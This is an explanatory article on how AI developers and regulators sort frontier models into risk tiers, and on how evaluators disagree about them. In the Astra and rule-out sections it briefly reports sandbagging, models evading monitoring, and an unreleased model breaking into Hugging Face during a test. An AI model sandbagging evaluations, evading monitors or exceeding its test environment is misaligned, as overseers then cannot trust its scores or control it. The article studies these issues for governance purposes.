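# Assigning AI systems to risk tiers when evaluators disagree

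## What is a risk tier, and in what ways can evaluators disagree about one?

A risk tier is one of a few ordered categories that an AI company or regulator uses to classify models by capability or risk. Each tier comes with its own safeguards or legal duties. A developer may be able to sell a low-tier model after routine testing, but may have to protect a high-tier model more strongly against theft or hold it back. A threshold is the written condition that separates one tier from the next, and an evaluator is anyone, inside or outside the developer, who judges which side of it a model falls on. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Evaluators often disagree about the tier of such a model, but the public usually sees only one label.

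### Why institutions divide a continuous hazard

The hazard an AI system poses varies continuously. A model can be anywhere from slightly to greatly useful to someone planning a cyberattack, and it can be strong in chemistry and weak at hacking. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, sketches how tiers reduce this variation to categories such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable", based on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be. For a minor harm, an 85% chance might count as acceptable and a 95% chance as unacceptable, while for a serious harm, 1% might be acceptable and 5% unacceptable.

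*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how nuclear regulation uses numerical thresholds. In Britain, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those thresholds, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The two thresholds divide a continuous range of probabilities into three tiers, each with its own rule.

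The main attraction of risk tiers is that the institution settles its response before the test result comes in. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that dealing with chemical, biological or advanced cyber threats may take a lot of money and lead time, so a developer cannot wait for a bad test result before starting. Tier labels are also easy to pass on and enforce, because an inspector can check whether a tier 3 model has tier 3 safeguards without redoing the risk estimate.

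Sorting into tiers hides differences within a tier and magnifies small differences at a boundary. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, gives an example from car safety, where engineers score a hazard on several scales, add up the scores and read off an integrity level. Lowering one borderline score can move a product from level D, the strictest, to level C and halve the development effort, so people will argue hard over that score. This kind of sorting may not improve decisions as clearly as its popularity suggests. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research testing whether decisions improve with risk matrices, the tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority.

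### Capability, risk and legal class

People use "risk level" for at least three different things, and some apparent disagreements come from nothing more than that.

Capability is what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal, transmissible pathogen. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety engineers divide risk into inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, and residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are in place. A legal class depends on a fact that legislators have picked out, such as how a system is used or how much computation was used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, a general-purpose model is presumed to present "systemic risk" if its training took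 more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

Koessler and colleagues treat training computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure, and risk is what people care about. They recommend using computation only as a first filter and capability as the main trigger, because direct estimates of risk are still too unreliable to base a decision on. Most developers have also settled on capability. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect context, such as who is trying to do harm, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

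A single model can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Suppose a developer trains a very large model that is expert in virology and lets only a few vetted laboratories use it. Its capability is high, its residual risk may be low, and the size of its training run determines its legal class before anyone has tested it. If one evaluator rates this model "high" and another rates it "low", they may not disagree, because one may be rating its capability and the other its residual risk.

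Evaluators can also agree about what a model can do but disagree about how much risk it poses. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research was very low, mainly because the model could not fully automate AI research, which Anthropic treats as an early indicator for other fields. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed about the capability in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but was "uncertain" whether that was enough to call the risk low. A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the overall direction would not fully automate research, but it could still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

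### Tiers are ordinal

An ordinal scale puts things in order and leaves the distances between them undefined. Tier 3 is above tier 2, but nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 1 to 2. Any renumbering that preserves the order is therefore just as correct as the original, and a statistic whose verdict changes with the numbering tells us about the numbering. Averages have this defect. Suppose three evaluators place model A in tiers 2, 2 and 2, and model B in tiers 1, 2 and 4:

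- Number the four tiers 1, 2, 3, 4, and A averages 2.0 against 2.3 for B, so B looks worse.
- Number the same tiers 1, 5, 6, 7, and A averages 5.0 against 4.3 for B, so A looks worse.

The median judgement is the second tier for both models under either numbering. This is why Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which set out the distinction, allowed medians and percentiles on ordinal scales but ruled out means "in the strictest propriety". However, the median hides the fact that one evaluator put model B in the top tier. Stevens also conceded that averaging ranks often gives useful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps are. For AI the steps could be very unequal, if the lowest threshold separates harmless from annoying and the highest separates serious from catastrophic.

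Coarse ratings can put hazards in the wrong order even before anyone averages the ratings. Krisper compares two fuel leaks under an American military standard. One releases an ounce five times an hour, and the other releases ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the top rating for frequency. The small leak gets the lowest severity rating and is classed as a medium risk, while the large one is classed as high. Yet the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

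### Four sources of disagreement

Anthropic based its case about Claude Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic used the answers to help decide whether a higher tier applied. METR's review of the survey illustrates most of the ways evaluators disagree.

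Evaluators sometimes disagree because they have different evidence. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It agreed because it also had its own test results and knew that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Sharing evidence or gathering more is the obvious way to resolve this kind of disagreement.

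Evaluators can also read the same evidence differently. Anthropic treated the staff survey as one of its main grounds for ruling the capability out, but METR thought the answers showed little about the level of risk. The survey covered only sixteen people, and it asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which might have nudged them towards low answers. METR's controlled trials on AI and programmers' productivity had also left it sceptical that people judge well how much AI affects their work. Collecting a hundred more answers to the same questionnaire would enlarge the sample but wouldn't fix the wording or show that staff judge AI's effects well. A test of whether the answers are reliable, such as comparing staff forecasts with what the model later managed, could reduce the disagreement.

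In both situations the doubt is epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt that comes from missing knowledge and that more evidence could reduce. Vagueness is doubt that comes from an imprecisely worded threshold, and more testing cannot remove it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for committing to measure its models' accuracy on public biology benchmarks without indicating what accuracy would be concerning. Two evaluators could agree that a model answered 70% of the questions correctly and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's survey shows signs of the same problem. Five of the 16 staff did not at first choose the lowest answer. After following up with them, Anthropic attributed this partly to their having forecast "an easier or different threshold". Vague wording does no harm when testing shows that a model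 is far from the range where the threshold is unclear, but if the model is within that range, someone has to rewrite the threshold.

Evaluators who agree on the evidence, its meaning and the wording may still differ in their tolerance for error. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR objected that this left the true figure anywhere between 0% and 50%, and suggested adding an option for chances below 1%. METR raised this as a flaw in the measurement, but how fine the scale needs to be depends on how sure an evaluator wants to be. The survey would have been enough for an evaluator willing to rule out a tier whenever the chance was below 50%, but very little help to one who wanted the chance below 1%. No experiment can show which of them has the right standard, because that depends on how bad it is to miss a danger compared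 with imposing needless safeguards. More testing helps only when it moves the probability so far up or down that both standards give the same answer.

### Four ways to report a result

After evaluators test a model, someone has to record the result. In a hypothetical scheme with four tiers, strict safeguards begin at tier 3. The evaluators think a hypothetical model, M, most probably belongs in tier 2, with a substantial chance that it belongs in tier 3. They think a second model, N, also most probably belongs in tier 2, but might belong in tier 1.

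| Form of report | Model M | Model N |
|---|---|---|
| Single tier | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Tier with a confidence label | Tier 2, medium confidence | Tier 2, medium confidence |
| Plausible range | Tiers 2 to 3 | Tiers 1 to 2 |
| Tier distribution (tiers 1, 2, 3, 4) | 4%, 55%, 40%, 1% | 40%, 55%, 4%, 1% |

The single tier is enough to trigger a response, but it does not show any of the evaluators' doubt. A reader cannot tell M from N, or either of them from a model that every evaluator confidently placed in tier 2.

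A confidence label is a word such as high, medium or low attached to the chosen tier. It records that there was doubt but not the direction of the doubt, which matters most for a safety decision: M may need the strict safeguards and N almost certainly does not. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people interpret phrases such as "very likely" in different ways and often ignore guidelines that translate the words into numbers. It may also be unclear what the confidence is about. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* discusses the "probable carcinogen" label used by IARC, the international cancer research agency. The label looks like a statement of probability but is closer to a summary of how good the evidence is. "Medium confidence" in tier 2 could likewise mean a 55% chance, or a firm opinion based on thin data.

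A plausible range lists the adjacent tiers that the evidence leaves open, without probabilities. It shows whether the doubt points to a higher or lower tier, so M and N no longer look the same. It doesn't show how likely each tier is, so M's range would still be "tiers 2 to 3" if tier 3 were the more likely of the two. It also depends on a cut-off that readers may never see. Here the evaluators left out any tier they thought less than 5% likely, so the range omits the 1% chance that M belongs in the top tier.

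A tier distribution gives a probability for each tier, adding up to one. Readers can add the probabilities for the top two tiers to find a 41% chance that M belongs in tier 3 or above, against 5% for N. This sum is valid on an ordinal scale because it relies only on the order of the tiers, but an "average tier" calculated from the same figures would not be. A distribution also requires more from evaluators, who may be unable to justify choosing 40% over 30% and so may prefer to give a range.

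Even the full distribution doesn't show where the doubt came from. Five evaluators might each give tier 3 a 40% chance, or three might be almost sure of tier 2 and two almost sure of tier 3. Pooling the evaluators' probabilities, or combining them into one distribution, can produce much the same figures in both cases. The doubt could also be epistemic, in which case another month of testing would reduce it, or it could come from a vague threshold that no testing will sharpen. Evaluators have to state the source of the doubt next to the numbers if they want readers to know it.

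## How do AI companies decide which tier a model has reached?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a policy describing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. All three follow roughly the same process, in which staff test the model and write up the results, a safety official or committee reviews them, and senior figures decide. The companies differ in how much evidence they need before they move a model up a tier, and Anthropic has largely abandoned fixed tiers.

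### OpenAI: two thresholds and three numbered tiers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, called High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches Critical if it opens up a route to such harm that has no real precedent. In biology, for example, a High model could meaningfully help a novice make a known threat, and a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development as well for a Critical model. It dropped its "low" and "medium"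 levels in 2025 because they did not affect its decisions.

OpenAI starts with automated tests of some proxy for the dangerous capability, which it calls scalable evaluations. It sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, using its highest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that hardly ever refuses a request. Staff then compile the results into a Capabilities Report, with notes on anything that affects how to read them.

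The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve outside evaluators, expert attackers or laboratory studies. Test scores alone do not determine the group's conclusion, because it also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to go ahead. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides and can reject the recommendation. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

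In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. It has three numbered tiers instead of two thresholds. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical, and tier 1 covers everything below. Another table covers loss of control. Its lowest tier describes a model that deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations, and its highest describes one that outperforms the best human experts and can evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of that table exploratory. The framework has no table for harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better there than testing beforehand.

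The two documents also set different thresholds for serious harm. The newer one includes any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the thousands of deaths in the older one. The difference probably has little effect on a model's tier in cyber and biology, since the capability descriptions are nearly identical.

### Anthropic: a periodic report on risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is now at version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

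- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons;
- replacing the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones;
- having enough access and autonomy, in a high-stakes setting, to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams.

Anthropic assesses its models against these thresholds in a Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what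 to do with the models. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the decision only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway.

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not commit to setting a warning score for each test in advance. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

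### Google DeepMind: an alarm before the threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version appeared in September 2025, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took measures against it. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold set below the Critical Capability Level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, consults experts as needed and draws up a response plan.

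The gap between the two lines is a safety margin that gives the company time to prepare. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the Critical Capability Level. The company thought a revised version might reach that level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

Shanghai AI Laboratory also draws two lines, but it specifies safeguards for models that fall between them. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), a model below the "yellow line" is in the green zone and is suitable for routine deployment with monitoring. A model between the yellow line and the "red line" is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory placed none of the recent models it tested in the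 red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models. A yellow result means that a model needs more protection now, whereas an alert at Google DeepMind starts an investigation into whether more protection is needed. However, the laboratory rated other developers' models as well as its own, and those developers had not agreed to act on the ratings.

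### How the rule-out standard works

Under the rule-out standard, a developer treats a model as being in a tier unless evidence shows that it is not, so when the evidence is unclear, the developer assigns the higher tier. If the developer instead required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, the same unclear evidence would leave it in the lower tier.

The standard fits the tests that developers can run. They can't safely find out whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack from start to finish, so they test for skills that such an attack would require, such as solving problems in laboratory work. A model that lacks a necessary skill cannot provide the full help, but one that has it may still fall short in another. OpenAI states in its governance framework that some evaluations can help to rule a threshold out, but that passing them "does not establish that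 the threshold has actually been reached".

A test like this can provide stronger evidence when a model fails than when it passes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, and that 95% of models that have reached it would pass the test, as would 50% of those that have not. If the model fails, the chance that it has reached the threshold falls to about 2%, and the evaluators may be willing to rule the tier out. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%. The model is still more likely to be below the threshold, but under the rule-out standard the developer puts it in the higher tier.

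Failing a test also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome sandbagging, or else to assume a conservative upper limit on what the model could have scored. A low score rules out a tier only if it is low enough to allow for these errors.

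Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a sixfold "buffer" between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which a model might reach the threshold. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, which applies the rule-out standard but leaves the size of the safety margin to judgement.

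OpenAI reports in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing thresholds it could not rule out, "out of an abundance of caution", but it does not promise to do so every time. The practice also makes labels harder to interpret, because "High" may mean that OpenAI found the capability or only that it could not rule it out. OpenAI's wording sometimes indicates which, as when it refers to a model that it "treated as" High in cybersecurity, but a reader who sees only the tier cannot tell.

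### Claude Opus 4: a tier applied without a finding

Anthropic first applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version then in force, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The relevant threshold concerned helping people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

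The biological evidence was the difficult part. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model, describes a trial in which participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as much. A third group used Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, and averaged 42%. The groups were small and the error margins wide, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A written plan is also only a proxy for real-world success, which requires getting materials and making things work.

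Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every earlier model, and that a firm answer would take more study. It called the new protections precautionary and provisional. In the same announcement it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, and ruled out ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, even though Sonnet 4 had also helped its users. Anthropic had to judge where between 42% and 63% the threshold could no longer be ruled out, and it based that judgement on many other tests as well as this one.

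Anthropic protected the model by adding classifiers, separate AI models that watch for and block dangerous exchanges about weapons, and by tightening security to make the model harder to steal. Waiting for certainty would have meant delaying the release or releasing with weaker protections, while the downside of being too cautious was some extra refusals on a narrow set of topics.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also changed what ASL-3 required. The amended security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen if someone found a way to defeat the safeguards than if someone stole the model. The argument is reasonable, but the change meant that ASL-3 required slightly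 different protections in late May than at the start of the month.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI applied stricter controls to its model Astra when it was unsure whether the model had Critical cyber capability, and later confirmed that it did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this capability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

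A model meets the Critical cyber threshold if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Before it had settled the question, OpenAI moved testing into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

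The *Preparedness Framework* gave OpenAI little guidance here. It required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards a Critical model needed, which OpenAI had never done. It did not specify whether this also applied to a model that OpenAI merely could not rule out as Critical. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls while holding back certain larger runs. It attributed the two-week pause to a separate incident, in which another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 18 August, while applying its top tier for the first time, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the entire framework that defined the tier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

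OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI described several pieces of evidence, of rather different value:

- Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of whether models can turn *known* flaws into working attacks. This says little about finding unknown ones, and OpenAI worried that material from the test had found its way into the training data.
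- OpenAI then built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and needed far less computation. In the process it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
- Experts set Astra against a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

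The expert assessments changed the finding most. In the known-flaw tests, Astra had shown a skill that a Critical model would need, which was reason to suspect it might be Critical. In the expert assessments, it did what the Critical threshold describes, at least on the systems tested.

The published evidence still does not fully match the threshold's wording. The threshold refers to "many" important systems and to flaws of every severity, while OpenAI described expert results on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not explain how many systems would count as "many", and said only that the investigation "all together" had led to its conclusion. Someone who read the threshold strictly could accept every result and still place Astra in the tier below. That disagreement would not have affected the safeguards if OpenAI had kept applying the rule-out standard, since the same person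 would hardly have claimed that Critical capability was *ruled out*.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, after judging that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers. In one set of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

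OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. OpenAI had instructed the model to behave this way, and its other tests suggested that Astra respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor did. But the finding matters for future tier decisions because the rule-out standard depends on trusting a low score. If models can hide their abilities this well, developers will find it harder to rule out any tier by testing and will have to rely more on evidence that a model isn't trying to hide its abilities.

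### Why Anthropic replaced lists of controls with arguments

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of capability and the protections each one required. Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

Anthropic moved away from assigning models to levels in stages. In October 2024 it decided that "ASL" would refer only to sets of safeguards, not models. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. The reason given in the change log is that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be close to the biological threshold but far from the one for automated research, and a single level would hide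 that difference.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Similar difficulty with Opus 4 had led Anthropic to apply the higher tier. Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 in the lower tier but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what the higher tier would have required. A few months earlier, it had promised such reports for its future frontier models so that the tier decision would matter less.

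Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It now considers a specific list of controls for future capabilities "overly rigid", and instead describes what a developer should be able to argue. If a model can help novices make known weapons, the developer should have a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a model can replace rare experts, the argument must also cover well-funded groups. Anthropic still suggests measures that such an argument would probably need. It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to meeting them if its competitors do not. Its firm plans for itself are more modest, such as keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help with weapons.

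Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes the new approach. Its section on misaligned models consists of numbered claims, including that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely". A critic can dispute claim 3.2 without disputing the others, which would be impossible if the company published only a tier label. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes structured arguments of this kind as an aspiration for its training runs.

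Arguments leave a lot more room for dispute than listed controls do. Two inspectors who agree that a company has installed a control may still disagree about whether its argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments, ideally through regulation.

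Anthropic has also kept thresholds, and the one for automated research has been especially troublesome. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace at which models improve or doubling the productivity of researchers, so version 3.1 specified the pace of improvement. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, for a ninefold improvement. Two such years in one would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), while doubling researchers' productivity might bring far less.

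Version 3.4 clarified whether the threshold is met when AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that it is not, because it wants to catch the point at which progress becomes self-reinforcing. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it had to rewrite the threshold to resolve this and the earlier ambiguity.

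Anthropic can now meet the threshold without any of its models meeting it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. The filing and the system card are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one. But some duties in the policy, such as mandatory outside review of a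 heavily redacted report, apply when a *model* crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether a company-wide finding triggers them.

### What the policies say about disagreement

OpenAI's rules establish who decides when the Safety Advisory Group disagrees, but they include little about what happens to the losing view. If the group cannot agree, its chair decides. The company's leadership can overrule the group or act without it, and the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. But the framework does not require anyone to record how the members split or to publish a dissenting opinion, so a five-to-four vote could produce the same public record as a unanimous one. Outside experts may contribute opinions if the group wants them, but the framework does not require the group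 to ask.

Anthropic allows much more open disagreement. Internal criticism of a Risk Report goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and then to the board and the trust. When outside reviewers take part, they must state whether they disagree with any key claim and why, and whether material that Anthropic removed from the public version is relevant to the disagreement. They publish their findings, and Anthropic does not restrict what they can include, except for confidential information.

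Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the trust requests one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has had important information redacted. Reviewers receive the report around the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and then have 30 days to comment, so their objections may arrive too late to affect the decision. The policy does not require Anthropic to answer those objections or to move a model up a tier because of them. Anthropic describes the arrangement as an experiment and hopes to complete reviews earlier in future.

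Google DeepMind's framework provides for expert advice once a model sets off an alert, but it has no procedure for handling conflicting advice. None of the three companies requires its evaluators to state a probability for each tier or to list the tiers that the evidence does not rule out.

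## How do laws and regulators place AI systems in tiers?

Developers write their own tiers and can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Governments also sort AI systems into classes, and a company that misclassifies its system can be fined. The European Union has the most elaborate scheme. California and New York set a size cut-off and apply one set of duties above it, while the US federal government has relied on voluntary agreements backed by occasional orders. The law usually requires a system to be put in a single class, but these regimes differ in how much doubt the supporting record can express.

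### The EU AI Act's classes

The EU AI Act sorts AI *systems*, meaning finished products such as a hiring tool, mainly by their use. It separately classifies general-purpose *models*, which developers use to build many such products.

| Class | What puts something in it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A banned practice, such as manipulating people against their will | Since February 2025; bans on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026 |
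| High-risk | A safety role in a regulated product, or a use on the Act's list | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses; from 2 August 2028 for products |
| Transparency duties | Talking to people, or generating text, images, audio or video | Since 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
| Everything else | None of the above | No duties specific to the class |
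| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Capabilities matching the most advanced models | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules had been due in August 2026. A system already on sale when they start to apply is mostly exempt until its design changes significantly.

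These classes can overlap, so they don't form a strict ranking. A chatbot that screens job applicants can be high-risk and also have transparency duties, and the model it runs on can be in the systemic-risk class.

A company judges for itself whether the rules for the prohibited and transparency classes cover its system. A regulator that disagrees can investigate and impose a penalty, which the company can challenge in court. The regulator is usually a national authority, but for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, it is the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

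Even the top class is vaguely defined in places. One of the new bans covers systems that can make sexual images of real people but were not designed to. It prohibits such a system if that outcome is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and more testing would not settle what counts as adequate.

### When a provider decides that its system is not high-risk

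*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act, lists two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first is that the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety check. The second is that the system's use is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring.

A system on the list can still escape the class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet one of four conditions:

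- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. The conditions leave much open to dispute. Suppose a tool summarises job applications before a manager reads them. The seller may call this preparatory work, while a critic may reply that the summaries largely determine who gets an interview.

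The provider first decides whether a listed system is high-risk. If it concludes that the system is not, it must document its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. According to ai-act-law.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, a national authority that has "sufficient reason" to consider the system high-risk carries out its own evaluation. It can then order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 80* adds that an uncooperative provider may face fines and provisional measures. These disputes will not arise until December 2027, when the rules for listed uses begin to apply.

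The procedure places the system either in the class or outside it. The provider's written assessment can include doubts or conflicting opinions, but the provider has to show it only to an authority that requests it. The Digital Omnibus also reduced what providers must enter in the public database, from a short summary of their grounds to a statement of which condition they rely on. The European Union justified the change as a way to cut costs and noted that authorities can still request the full assessment.

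Lawmakers decided that the old definition of "safety component" was too unclear for providers to apply, so they rewrote it to exclude AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The European Commission was also supposed to publish guidelines with worked examples by February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft that summer, open for comment until 23 July.

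### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to have high impact capabilities.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

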